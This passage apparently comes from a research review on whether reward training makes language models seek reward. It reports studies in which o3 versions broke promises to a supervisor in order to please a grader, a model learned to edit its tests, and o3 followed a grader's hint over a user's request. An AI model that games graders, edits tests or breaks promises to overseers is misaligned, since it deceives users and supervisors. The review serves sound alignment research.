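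*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against Turner's view. A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what people want behave alike whenever the grader rewards what people want. To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. If each copy adopts the style that its grader supposedly prefers, the original model probably gives more weight to the grader than to users. The method usually worked on models that the researchers had trained to please a particular group.

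They applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reward training and given no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

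| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. Training that directly rewarded cheating had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b originally shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version that had learned to edit its tests shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

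These results make it hard to argue that reward training leaves models indifferent to reward. But working out what the grader will score highly and doing it could itself be a habit that reward has strengthened. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for another purpose. They also studied only one training run of o3, mostly with short programming tasks.

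Some other evidence comes closer to Turner's standard. In one hand-picked transcript, a user asked o3 for an odd number, but the model also saw a note showing that the grader rewarded even ones, and it chose to satisfy the grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions during training. Neither result shows a model trying to change the reward signal itself. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* also challenges how researchers have interpreted some of the transcripts, and quotes the researchers' own view that such reasoning may be hard to classify as an end in itself.

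Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward when reward training begins. *Demand characteristics* compares these models to experimental subjects who guess the study's purpose and adjust their behaviour. If a model reasons about what its grader will reward and gets a high score, training strengthens that reasoning too.

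Turner's argument is about policy gradients and doesn't depend on gating, so evidence for or against it has little bearing on the striatum. The comparison with people is also weaker for language models than for Turner's robot. Children come to care about friends and food long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, but a language model has read about graders before it receives its first reward.
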